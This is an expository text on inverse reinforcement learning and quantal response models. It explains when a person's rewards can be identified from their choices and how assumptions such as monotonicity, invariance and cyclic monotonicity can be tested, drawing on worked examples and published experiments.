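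Economists often choose among such rewards with a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. The last row of the table does this for staying. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that such a rule always leaves exactly one reward that fits. The rule therefore identifies the reward but doesn't make the model testable. If the rule is false, as it is for a traveller who enjoys staying at the cabin, the model still fits just as well.

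The ambiguity matters only for some uses of the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues also show that all the rewards in the family give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared. If the model is true, a machine that plans for the traveller under the normal bus service could safely use any row of the table. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that there is no such guarantee once the transition probabilities change, even slightly.

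Skalse and Abate also consider rewards that depend on where an action leads, which adds another freedom. We can raise the reward for one possible outcome and lower it for another, as long as the average for the action stays the same. If an outcome never happens in the observed environment, its reward can be anything. For example, we can't learn from the traveller's choices under normal service how they would feel about paying for a bus that doesn't come.

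As with the three prizes, doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. This trade-off is mostly harmless for planning, since doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy is better, but it matters if we want to compare how strongly two people feel.

### Perfect plans and noisy plans

The soft Bellman equations describe maximum causal entropy. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary optimal values, which ignore the person's future mistakes:

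Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·max Q*(s′, a′)

Here "max" picks the best action a′ in the next state.

The two models can predict that a person will favour different actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a final choice with only one option, which has zero reward. Another action gives no reward and leads to a final choice among ten options, all with zero reward. With β at 1 and γ at 0.9, someone who values actions by Q* takes the second action 27% of the time, because its reward is lower. Under maximum causal entropy, having ten options is worth log(10), or 2.3, before discounting, so the person takes the second action 75% of the time. Skalse and Abate note that maximum causal entropy can favour actions that are worse by ordinary optimal values. Whether such a person "chooses better options more often" therefore depends on which values we use.

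If the reward is free, however, we can't tell the models apart in one environment. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model with ordinary optimal values can also produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Their construction, which is similar to the log-policy reward, sets Q*(s, a) to (1/β)·log π(a|s) and subtracts the discounted value of the best next action to get r. For leaving town, this gives a reward of −0.43 instead of −0.50. The rewards that fit are again unique up to shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward the same.

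### When the planning procedure is unknown too

So far we have assumed that we know how the person turns rewards into actions. But people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks, so we might want to learn their planning procedure from behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what goes wrong if we assume nothing about that procedure.

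They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. An explanation of behaviour is then a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy. For simplicity, the policy picks a single action in each state. Suppose the traveller always goes to the cabin and stays there. Three degenerate explanations fit perfectly:

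- The person wants nothing, and their planner returns this policy whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The planner that ignores the reward fits the behaviour whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching the person in more environments may not help, although it can help with the ambiguity from reward shaping.

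We can also reverse any sensible explanation and still fit the same choices. A traveller who seems to love the cabin and plan well might instead hate it and plan as badly as possible. In the Boltzmann model, if we change the sign of β and of every reward, the values Q and V change sign too, and the choice probabilities stay the same in every environment. So when the reward is free, we can't test the usual assumption that β is positive by watching what people choose.

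Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Every explanation that fits lets us compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
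2. The degenerate explanations need little more than the policy and a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum.
3. A sensible explanation has to say which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. People judge this differently across cultures, and even the same person may change their mind, so it probably requires information that the policy doesn't contain.
4. Reversing a sensible explanation only takes two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

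The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and the case for it is mostly qualitative. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign take little code. Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Armstrong about the result, calls the proof suggestive but adds that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other ways of penalising complicated models. But the point about reversed explanations relies on much weaker assumptions than the rest, since two minus signs add little complexity by almost any measure.

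Armstrong's post gives an example of an agent whose reward remains open even when we know its entire program. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses another. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides it. It may always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch lets it do so. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. All three descriptions are consistent with the program.

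How serious this problem is depends on how much we are willing to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that some minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward may be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. People must therefore already share assumptions of this kind.

Some researchers have added a specific bias to the planner, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimated it along with the preferences. Others have started from a noisily rational planner and let a learning algorithm adjust it. Skalse and Abate report that one attempt to learn the planner, by Shah and colleagues in 2019, ran into significant practical difficulties.

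Unlike a completely free planner, one with one or two unknown parameters can remain testable. Each extra parameter removes at most one of the restrictions that a model places on the data, so the model is still testable if it has more restrictions than extra parameters. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person pursues a reward or avoids it, so we have to assume the answer or get it from another source.

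### Simpler rewards

Giving the reward fewer parameters than the behaviour has probabilities creates restrictions. A common choice is a reward that depends only on the state, which has |S| values. Adding a constant to all of them does not change the predicted behaviour, so only |S| − 1 differences determine the |S|(|A| − 1) probabilities. This leaves at least |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 restrictions.

One such restriction applies to the traveller's behaviour. If the reward depends only on the place, the gain from leaving town equals the loss from leaving the cabin. The odds of leaving town must therefore be the inverse of the odds of leaving the cabin, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The actual figures, 60.4% and 8.1%, add up to 68.5%, so no reward that depends only on the place can explain them.

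Yet the traveller follows the noisy-rational model exactly, because we built the example that way. The test fails because taking the bus has a drawback that the reward leaves out. As with known payoffs, a failure only shows that some part of the combined model is false.

We can also describe the reward with a few features. The traveller's reward could consist of the daily benefit of the cabin and the cost of the bus. These two parameters can match any two percentages between 0% and 100%, so the model is still saturated in one environment, but it is simple enough to make predictions in others. If β is 1 and γ is 0.9, the percentages under normal service imply that both parameters equal 1, and the model then predicts 40.2% and 16.8% for the strike.

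In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) observe that using fewer features also makes the reward easier to identify and interpret. But a smaller set of features may omit something the person cares about.

### One reward in two environments

We can also leave the reward completely free and observe the person in two environments with different transition probabilities. The model is then testable because we assume that the reward function is the same in both.

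Let π₁ and π₂ be the two policies, and T₁ and T₂ the transition probabilities. Suppose that we know β and γ. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two must agree for every state and action:

(1/β)·log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ·Σ T₁(s′|s, a)·V₁(s′) = (1/β)·log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ·Σ T₂(s′|s, a)·V₂(s′)

There are |S||A| of these equations, one for each action in each state. We observe the policies and know the transition probabilities, so the only unknowns are the state values V₁ and V₂, of which there are 2|S|. Adding the same constant to all of them raises both sides equally, so one unknown is a free constant that can't help with the fit. At most 2|S| − 1 unknowns do any work, which leaves at least

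|S||A| − (2|S| − 1) = |S||A| − 2|S| + 1

restrictions that the observed probabilities must satisfy by themselves.

Counting probabilities directly gives the same number. Two policies contain 2|S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, and the reward function has |S||A| − 1 useful parameters. With ten states and three actions, there are at least 40 − 29 = 11 restrictions. With two actions, the formula gives one restriction for any number of states. A third environment would add at least |S|(|A| − 1) more restrictions.

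The traveller has two states and two actions, so there is one restriction. The log-odds of leaving town depend on the extra reward for travelling plus the discounted chance of reaching the cabin times its extra value. The log-odds of leaving the cabin contain the same second term with a minus sign. Adding the two log-odds cancels these terms and leaves only the extra rewards for travelling. The strike doesn't change those rewards, so the product of the two odds must be the same with and without it.

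Under normal service, the odds of leaving town are 1.53 and the odds of leaving the cabin are 0.089, so their product is about 0.14. During the strike, the odds are 0.67 and 0.20, and the product is again about 0.14. The product stays the same for all three rewards in the table, although their predictions for the strike differ widely. If we see the person leave town on 40% of mornings during the strike, they must leave the cabin on about 17%. If they left the cabin on 40% as well, the product would be 0.44, and no reward function could explain their behaviour.

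Two environments can also identify the reward, as Cao and colleagues first showed. Rolland and colleagues gave an easily checked version of their condition. The equations can be written as a matrix with one column for each unknown state value, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The traveller's two environments meet this condition. The strike percentages of 40.2% and 16.8% therefore identify the reward, up to a constant, as the one in which the cabin is worth 1 and the bus is worth −1, and exclude the other two rows of the table.

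Some environments are too similar for a person's choices in them to reveal the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it one way in the first environment and another way in the second gives the same result. Rolland and colleagues prove that this always happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. Someone may enjoy sunny days, but if they can't affect the weather, their choices may not reveal this preference, even in many environments.

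The model imposes more restrictions when the reward is less identified, because fewer unknowns can explain differences in behaviour. In the extreme case of two identical environments, every choice probability must be the same in both, which gives |S|(|A| − 1) restrictions. These only test whether the person behaves consistently, and many other models would also satisfy them.

A similar weakness remains when the environments differ. Someone who leaves town purely out of habit on 60.4% of mornings, whether or not there is a strike, satisfies every restriction, because the log-policy reward explains this behavior in any number of environments. The test can therefore reject some ways of reacting to a change, but it can't show that a person who doesn't react is pursuing a goal.

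The test also assumes that β stays fixed. If the strike made the person's choices noisier, the sum of the log-odds would shrink in proportion to β. Leaving each place on 40% of mornings would then fit the model if β was about 60% lower during the strike.

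## Requiring better options to be chosen more often

The Boltzmann formula is based on a much looser idea, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In 2005, Goeree and colleagues proposed a way to test that idea without assuming the formula, in decisions where the researcher knows the payoffs.

### Four axioms

Regular QRE drops the noise distribution. It allows any rule for turning expected payoffs into choice probabilities, called a response function, that satisfies four axioms:

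- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability, whatever the payoffs.
- **Continuity:** the probabilities change smoothly as the payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness:** raising the expected payoff of one action alone raises the probability of that action.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than an action with a lower one.

The definition of equilibrium stays the same.

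Interiority and continuity are technical assumptions that no finite record can refute, because an action that nobody has taken may still have a tiny probability, and a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of points. Together with monotonicity, however, continuity implies that actions with equal payoffs have equal probabilities. If their probabilities differed, raising the payoff of the less popular action slightly would have to make it the more probable one, and continuity rules out such a jump.

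Haile and colleagues point out that responsiveness and monotonicity are the axioms with economic content. But responsiveness concerns how choices change when payoffs change, and in a single game we see each player at only one set of expected payoffs. So of the two, only monotonicity can rule out any observed behavior.

### What the order excludes

As with i.i.d. noise, the choice frequencies must follow the order of the payoffs. J options can come in J! orders (J × (J − 1) × … × 1), each covering an equal share of the possible combinations, so monotonicity leaves 1/J! of them when all the payoffs differ:

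| Options | Share of combinations that monotonicity allows | What the Boltzmann model allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | the same 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | a curve |
| 4 | 4.2% | a curve |
| 5 | 0.8% | a curve |

With two options, the Boltzmann model with a free, positive β therefore rules out only what monotonicity also rules out. With three, monotonicity allows much more than the Boltzmann model does, including the split of 51%, 26% and 23% that contradicted that model.

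In a game, the order of the payoffs depends on what the other player does. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a version of matching pennies in which Row has one unusually large prize. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let p be the probability that Column plays Left and q the probability that Row plays Up. Up is worth 10p − 1 to Row and Down is worth 1 − 2p, so Up is better when p is above 1/6. Left is better for Column when q is below 1/2.

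Suppose p is below 1/6. Then Down is better for Row, who must play Up less than half the time. That makes Left better for Column, who must play it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. So p must be above 1/6. Row then plays Up more than half the time, which makes Right better for Column, so p must be below 1/2. The allowed outcomes form a rectangle with p between 1/6 and 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 1, which covers a sixth of all possible outcomes.

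The prize determines how demanding the test is. If it is 1 instead of 9, the game is symmetric and regular QRE allows only one outcome, in which both players choose each action half the time. As the prize grows without limit, the share of outcomes it allows rises towards a quarter. If the prize is 0, the allowed rectangle has p between 1/2 and 2/3 and q below 1/2. This rectangle touches the one for a prize of 9 only at the point where both players choose each action half the time. Players who behaved the same way in both of these games would therefore refute the model unless they were at that point, even if their noise changed completely from one game to the other.

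### Noise that keeps the order

Researchers who want to model the noise explicitly can still guarantee monotonicity by assuming that the noise is exchangeable, as Goeree and colleagues prove. The circle example violates this symmetry condition.

Suppose ticket A is worth $1 more than ticket B, and the person takes B on a day when B's random term is +$2 and A's is zero. If the noise is exchangeable, a day with the two terms swapped is equally likely. On that day the person takes A, which has both the higher value and the higher random term. Every day on which the person takes B therefore has a matching day on which they take A. The reverse isn't true, because when both terms are zero the person takes A, and swapping the terms changes nothing. So the person takes A more often. This still holds when the menu has other options, because a random term that puts B above all of them would also put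 A above them.

I.i.d. noise is exchangeable, but so is normal noise with equal variances and the same correlation between every pair of options. The extra generality is useful when researchers pool data from different people. In *Quantal response equilibria with heterogeneous agents*, Golman (2011) found that if one representative person is used to model a mixed population, that person's noise can't be i.i.d. across actions except in rare cases, even if every real person's noise is. Monotonicity is easier to preserve, because if everyone faces the same expected payoffs and chooses better actions more often, the group does too.

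### Noise that breaks the order

Some plausible kinds of noise violate monotonicity, including errors shared by similar options. Suppose a menu contains two $9 tickets, one that pays if a coin lands heads and one that pays if it lands tails, along with ticket B, which pays $4 for certain. Each coin ticket is worth $4.50. The person's errors about the two coin tickets are likely to be correlated, as with the parallel bus routes, so assume the tickets share a random term. With Gumbel noise and a β of 0.85, the person prefers the coin tickets to B 60% of the time. If they then pick heads or tails arbitrarily, each coin ticket gets 30% of the choices, while B, the worst option, gets 40%. Haile and colleagues note that nested logit, a model often used for groups of similar options, violates exchangeability by design.

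Options can also differ in how hard they are to judge. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3 with independent normal noise, which has a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The worst option is chosen whenever its random term is above about 2, which happens 26% of the time. The best option is chosen 74% of the time, and the middle option almost never. Goeree and colleagues say the worst and best options are each chosen about half the time, but that would require a much larger variance. With only two options, the better one is still chosen more often when the normal noise is unequal, because the difference between the two random terms is symmetric around zero.

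Habits can also lead people to choose a worse option more often than a better one. Suppose the options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the worst appears at the top of a screen. If a person clicks the top item without reading the list in 30% of choices, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the worst option gets 36% of the choices, the middle one 17% and the best 47%. The researcher can fix this by shuffling the list before every choice. The careless clicks then fall equally on all three options, and the shares become 16%, 27% and 57%.

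Goeree and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no systematic evidence that people choose worse options more often than better ones. If an experiment does find this, it is worth checking the screen layout before concluding that people prefer the worse options.

### Is regular QRE looser than explicit noise?

Goeree and colleagues presented regular QRE as more general than QRE with explicit noise. To show this, they constructed a response function that satisfies all four axioms but that no fixed noise distribution could produce. When the options are worth 1, 0 and −1, it gives the best option a probability of 72.4%. If the worst option improves from −1 to −0.5, the probability of the best option rises to 74.4%. When noise with a fixed distribution is added to the payoffs, improving one option can never make another more likely to be chosen.

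They also had a practical reason for wanting more freedom. If noise is added to payoffs and its distribution never changes, only the differences between payoffs affect choices. But people often make a 25-cent error when hundreds of dollars are at stake and rarely when choosing between pennies. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt with payoffs from a few dollars to several hundred. A rule based on powers of the payoffs, in which noise multiplies payoffs instead of adding to them, fitted the choices better.

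Haile and colleagues reply that this comparison depends on an unstated assumption of invariance, because it holds the noise distribution fixed while the payoffs change. If the noise can change too, one distribution can give 72.4% at the original payoffs and another can give 74.4% at the new ones. Explicit noise can then produce everything that regular QRE allows.

For comparisons within a single game, Goeree and colleagues showed that the two approaches allow the same outcomes in their matching pennies game, but left open what happens with more actions. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, found that with three or more actions, restricting the noise to forms that guarantee monotonicity can rule out some behaviour in which better options are chosen more often.

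Suppose a person chooses options worth 0, 1 and 2 with frequencies of 5%, 40% and 55%. The order is right, but exchangeable noise can't give the middle option more than a third of the choices. To see why, imagine that each time the person chooses, three random terms (high, medium and low) are dealt out to the three options. Exchangeability makes all six deals equally likely:

- In two deals, the best option gets the high term, so it wins.
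- In one deal, the worst option gets the high term and the best gets the medium one. The best option then beats the middle one.
- In one deal, the middle option gets the high term and the best gets the low one. The middle option may win.
- In one deal, the middle option gets the high term and the best gets the medium one. The middle option wins only if the high term exceeds the medium one by more than 1.
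- In one deal, the worst option gets the high term and the middle gets the medium one. The middle option wins only if the high term exceeds the medium one by less than 1.

The conditions in the last two deals can't both hold, so the middle option wins at most two of the six deals. This cap rules out a third of the combinations that monotonicity allows for these payoffs. The argument uses only one set of payoffs, so it doesn't depend on invariance.

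Velez and Brown prove a similar cap for any noise distribution that, if held fixed, would lead people to choose better options more often at all payoffs. They warn that a researcher who wants to assume only monotonicity, but expresses it as a model of noise, may reject behavior that is monotone.

### Keeping only the order

Within a single game, monotonicity supplies all the testable restrictions, so we can also drop the response functions. Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, define an equilibrium as any set of choice probabilities with the same ranking as the expected payoffs. The theory has no parameters to estimate. To test it, a researcher calculates each action's expected payoff from the observed choices and compares the ranking of actions by payoff with their ranking by frequency. If the rankings differ by more than chance can explain, the data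 reject logit QRE and every other QRE model that assumes monotonicity.

The other players' choices put a player's expected payoffs in a particular order, which leaves a player with J options at most 1/J! of the possible combinations of choice probabilities. The equilibria therefore cover at most that share of all outcomes, and usually less, but the share varies between games. *M Equilibrium* by Goeree and Louis (2018) includes a game in which A always pays 2, while B pays 4 if the other player also chooses B and 1 otherwise. Both players choose their better option more often if they both choose A more than two-thirds of the time, or if they both choose it less than half the time. These two regions cover 36% of all outcomes, compared with 17% in matching pennies with a prize of 9.

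Goeree and Louis also relax the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other's choices. In their M equilibrium, beliefs can be wrong and can differ from person to person, as long as they lead to the same ranking of actions as correct beliefs would. They tested this with five versions of matching pennies for which Nash equilibrium and various forms of QRE predict identical behaviour. People's choices differed significantly between the versions, and their stated beliefs did not match how others actually played. M equilibrium is consistent with both findings, but because it concerns rankings, it doesn't predict how large the differences between versions should be.

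### Treating players alike

Friedman and Mauersberger argue that regular QRE is too permissive in many games, and they add three axioms. Players with the same number of actions share a response function, choice probabilities depend only on differences between payoffs, and the labels of the actions don't matter. Two players in one game then provide two observations of the same response function, so responsiveness starts to exclude outcomes. A player with more at stake must favour the better action more strongly. For games with two actions per player, they prove that their symmetric QRE imposes only this rule and monotonicity.

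They compared the models on 16 matching pennies games from two earlier studies. Distance here means the straight-line distance between the observed pair of frequencies and the closest prediction, in a square with sides of length 1:

| Model | Average share of outcomes allowed | Average distance from the data | Games in which a statistical test rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit QRE | a curve | 0.064 | 11 of 16 |
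| Symmetric QRE | 7.6% | 0.036 | 6 of 16 |
| Regular QRE | 18.3% | 0.009 | 2 of 16 |

Every logit QRE is a symmetric QRE, and every symmetric QRE is a regular QRE, so the distances had to get smaller going down the table. The average distance for Nash equilibrium was 0.147.

Regular QRE has a good record for a model that allows less than a fifth of the outcomes, and some simple alternatives would have done worse. For example, suppose players followed the Nash equilibrium most of the time and otherwise chose at random. In the 12 games from a 2008 study by Selten and Chmura, one of the two players would then have chosen the worse action more often than the better one, violating monotonicity.

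The other four games came from McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. Regular QRE fitted all four exactly, but all four fell outside what symmetric QRE allows. In each, the second player chose less noisily than the first, given what each had at stake. The second player's decision was also easier, because their payoffs were symmetric and they only had to judge which action the opponent was more likely to take. Friedman and Mauersberger suggest that noise increases with the complexity of a decision, which QRE models normally leave out. If so, these games are evidence against the assumption that players share a response function, but not against monotonicity.

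### When nobody knows which option is better

To test monotonicity, a researcher needs to know how the options rank, which in reward learning is usually what they are trying to find out. Without that knowledge, choices from a single menu can't refute monotonicity. As with the Boltzmann model, we can choose rewards to fit any frequencies, here by ranking the options by how often they were chosen.

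Under monotonicity, we can infer the full ranking of the rewards from choice frequencies, whereas with unrestricted noise we could infer nothing about the rewards. But if monotonicity is false, the ranking will be wrong, and we can't detect the error from the frequencies. In the example with two coin tickets, this method would rank B first, although B is worth the least.

Monotonicity can still be partly tested when only part of the ranking is known. If one of three robot trajectories ends in a crash and everyone agrees that it is the worst, monotonicity requires people to choose it least often, which excludes two-thirds of the possible combinations of choice frequencies.

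## Holding the noise fixed while payoffs change

If the prize on ticket A rises from $10 to $14, we expect people to take it more often. Monotonicity doesn't require this, because it only restricts how the options rank within one decision. A person who took A 80% of the time before the increase and 60% afterwards could still satisfy it. To predict how choices respond to payoffs, Haile and colleagues add invariance, the assumption that the noise distribution stays the same when payoffs change.

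Invariance doesn't restrict the shape of the noise. The random terms can be correlated or lopsided, and they can be larger for some options than for others. In an earlier example, lopsided noise made a person take ticket B 90% of the time although it was worth $1 less than A. B's random term was +$1.50 with probability 0.9 and −$13.50 otherwise, and A's was +$0.25 or −$0.25. If we keep this noise and make A worth $1.50 more than B, the person takes B only when B's term is high and A's is low, which happens 45% of the time. If A is worth $2 more, the person never takes B. Once we choose noise to match one frequency, that noise therefore determines the frequencies at all other payoffs.

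### Two options

Let D be B's random term minus A's. The person takes A whenever D is smaller than A's advantage in payoff. Any D below $1 is also below $2, so when A's advantage rises from $1 to $2, the share of choices going to A can't fall. If it falls from 80% to 70%, no fixed noise distribution can explain the drop, even though the person chooses the better ticket most of the time in both cases.

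But any shares strictly between 0% and 100% pass the invariance test if they rise with A's advantage. Someone could choose A 1% of the time when it is worth $1 more than the alternative and 2% of the time when it is worth $2 more, and still pass. We can always draw a rising curve through such points and then adjust the noise distribution outside the observed range so that the noise averages zero. Invariance therefore tests whether people respond to a change in payoffs in the right direction, while monotonicity tests whether they favour the better option, and people can pass either test and fail the other.

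### More than two options

Haile and colleagues' second theorem extends the idea to any number of options. We rank the options by how much their expected payoffs rose between two decisions, starting with the largest rise. Under invariance, the probability of choosing the first option can't fall, nor can the combined probability of the first two, and so on down the list. Haile and colleagues call these sums rank-cumulative probabilities.

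For example, suppose the payoffs of three options rise by $2, $1 and $0. The first option must then be chosen at least as often as before, and the third no more often than before. The middle option's share can rise or fall.

The proof compares a group of options at the top of the list with the options outside it. Every member of the group gained at least as much as every outsider, so its lead over each outsider either grew or stayed the same. If a member of the group won at the old payoffs for some values of the random terms, it still beats every outsider at the new payoffs with the same values, so the winner still comes from the group. Under invariance, these values are as likely as before, so the group's total choice probability can't fall.

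Responsiveness, one of the axioms of regular QRE, is the special case in which only one option's payoff rises. Haile and colleagues' version is more useful in games, where changing one number in the payoff table usually changes several expected payoffs. If an action pays more, the other players may react in a way that makes its expected payoff lower than before. Researchers can calculate the new expected payoffs from the choices they observe, so they don't have to predict this reaction.

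### Cyclic monotonicity

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, used a related restriction that can compare many decisions at once. It starts from the average value of the best option, including its random term:

W(u) = E[max over j of (u(j) + ε(j))]

Here u(j) is the expected payoff of option j, ε(j) is its random term, and E stands for the average over all values of the random terms.

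1. If we raise u(j) by a tiny amount, the maximum rises by that amount when j is the winner and stays the same when it isn't. The slope of W with respect to u(j) is therefore the probability of choosing j. In mathematical terms, the choice probabilities are the gradient of W.
2. For any given values of the random terms, the maximum is a convex function of the payoffs, which means that it curves upwards or is straight. Averages of convex functions are also convex, so W is convex.
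3. A convex function never falls below its tangents. If u(k) and p(k) are the payoffs and choice probabilities in decision k, then W(u(k+1)) is at least W(u(k)) + p(k) · (u(k+1) − u(k)). The dot means that we multiply each option's probability by the change in its payoff and add up the results.
4. We write down this inequality for each step of a cycle of decisions that ends where it began, and add them all up. Each value of W appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

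Σ p(k) · (u(k+1) − u(k)) ≤ 0

This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. It depends on invariance, because if the noise distribution differed between decisions, the function W would differ too, and its values would no longer cancel.

For the two tickets, the cycle goes from an advantage of $1 to $2 and back. Only A's payoff changes, so the sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.1. This is positive, so the choices violate the condition.

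We can also read the sum as a missed gain. Compared with always taking B, the person gains an expected total of 0.8 × $1 + 0.7 × $2 = $2.20 over the two decisions. Swapping the choice frequencies between the decisions would have raised this to 0.7 × $1 + 0.8 × $2 = $2.30. Cyclic monotonicity holds when no such swap, or longer rotation of frequencies around a cycle of decisions, would raise the total payoff.

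With two options, checking pairs of decisions is enough. With more options, longer cycles of decisions can reveal violations that pairs don't. Suppose one of three options carries a $1 prize and the others pay nothing. The prize is on option 1 in the first decision, option 2 in the second and option 3 in the third. Each time, the person chooses the prize option 35% of the time, the next option (option 1 follows option 3) 45% of the time and the remaining option 20% of the time.

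If the person swapped frequencies between the first two decisions, they would win 20% of the time in one and 45% in the other, for a total of 65%. That is less than the 70% they get now, so this pair passes, and so do the other two. But if they used the first decision's frequencies in the second, the second's in the third and the third's in the first, they would win 45% of the time in all three.

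Two decisions are enough for this behaviour to violate Haile and colleagues' restriction. Option 2 gains the most when the prize moves to it, yet its share falls from 45% to 35%. The example shows that the cycle condition does not imply the rank-cumulative restriction for two games, contrary to what Melo and colleagues state. Choices that pass a test of cyclic monotonicity may therefore still be ones that no fixed noise distribution can produce.

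### Four card games

Melo and colleagues tested cyclic monotonicity with four versions of a card game. Row and Column each call out 1, 2 or J, for joker. In the basic version, Row gets 30 points and Column 10 if one player calls 1 and the other 2, or if both call J. Otherwise Row gets 10 and Column 30. The other versions change only Row's payoffs:

- In the second game, Row gets 55 points if both players call J.
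- In the third, Row gets 25 points instead of 10 if both call 1 or both call 2.
- In the fourth, Row gets 20 points instead of 10 if both call 1.

The participants were 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. They played both roles against randomly changing opponents. Each session used two or four of the games, with 10 or 20 rounds per game. Four games form 20 cycles, so the two roles together give 40 inequalities. The test statistic is the sum of the squared violations, with each violation measured in standard errors.

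For all participants combined, the statistic was 68.2, above the 30.0 needed to reject the model at the 5% level. Row's choices accounted for the entire statistic.

We can see what went wrong by comparing the first and fourth games. The expected payoffs in this table follow from how often Column made each call:

| Row's call | Expected payoff, first game | Expected payoff, fourth game | Row's share, first game | Row's share, fourth game |
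|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 34.9% | 22.0% |
| J | 17.3 | 17.3 | 37.8% | 30.7% |

The fourth game pays Row more for calling 1 when Column also calls 1. Row called 1 much more often, but so did Column, 48.7% of the time instead of 32.5%, which made 2 Row's best reply. The frequency of calling 2 fell the most even though its expected payoff rose the most. Row seems to have reacted to the changed payoff without anticipating Column's behaviour. Swapping Row's choice frequencies between the two games would have raised Row's total by only about 0.09 points.

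Melo and colleagues also tested each person separately. When they assumed that each person expected opponents to play as that person did in the other role, the test rejected the model for 29 of the 96 participants at the 5% level. When they instead used the average behaviour of each person's actual opponents, it rejected the model for 7 people as Row and 16 as Column. With the beliefs participants reported during the experiment, the figures were 5 of 59 as Row and 10 of 61 as Column. Allowing for risk aversion barely changed the results.

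The individual tests did not reject the model for more than two-thirds of participants, but these tests were much weaker than the pooled one. Melo and colleagues checked their method on simulated data with at least 250 rounds per game, while each participant played at most 20 rounds of any game. On average, participants' choice frequencies violated about 42% of the inequalities, but with so few rounds it is hard to distinguish real violations from chance.

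### Mixtures of different people

Melo and colleagues take the contrast between pooled and individual results as a sign that people differ substantially, and they connect it with Golman's work on mixed populations. Golman showed that a group of Boltzmann (logit) players with different values of β doesn't behave like a single Boltzmann player. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) examines what happens when a researcher fits a single β to such a group.

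Suppose that half the people have a β of 0.2 and the other half a β of 2:

| Payoff gap | Better option chosen, β = 0.2 | Better option chosen, β = 2 | Whole group | β that fits the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 52.7% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 55.0% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 64.6% | 99.8% | 82.2% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 88.1% | almost 100% | 94.0% | 0.28 |

The fitted β is close to the true average of 1.1 when the gap is tiny and falls as the gap grows. At large gaps the careful people hardly ever make mistakes, so almost all mistakes come from the careless ones. Golman proved that with two options the fitted β is always below the average when people differ, for the Boltzmann model and for any other noise whose distribution has a single peak. A researcher who ignores the mixture will therefore underestimate how rational people are, and may also conclude that noise grows with the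 stakes even though nobody's noise has changed.

This problem affects the Boltzmann formula but not cyclic monotonicity. The cycle condition adds up choice probabilities multiplied by changes in payoffs, so if every member of a group satisfies it at the same expected payoffs, the group's average probabilities do too. A mixed population also has a fixed noise distribution, which combines its members' individual noise, though it isn't Gumbel. Differences in noise between people therefore can't explain why the pooled data from the card games failed.

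Several other explanations are possible. Individual tests may have missed small violations by many people that showed up in the combined data. People may also have had different beliefs about their opponents. The games also weren't all played by the same people, since only one of the three sessions included the fourth game. Even if each person's noise distribution is invariant across games, the group's distribution can differ when different people play.

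### When the value of money is also unknown

Melo and colleagues had to assume how much players valued the points. In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) showed how to test QRE when both the noise distribution and the utility of money are unknown. They assume that more money is always better, that each player maximises expected utility plus noise, and that the noise distribution and the utility function stay the same across games.

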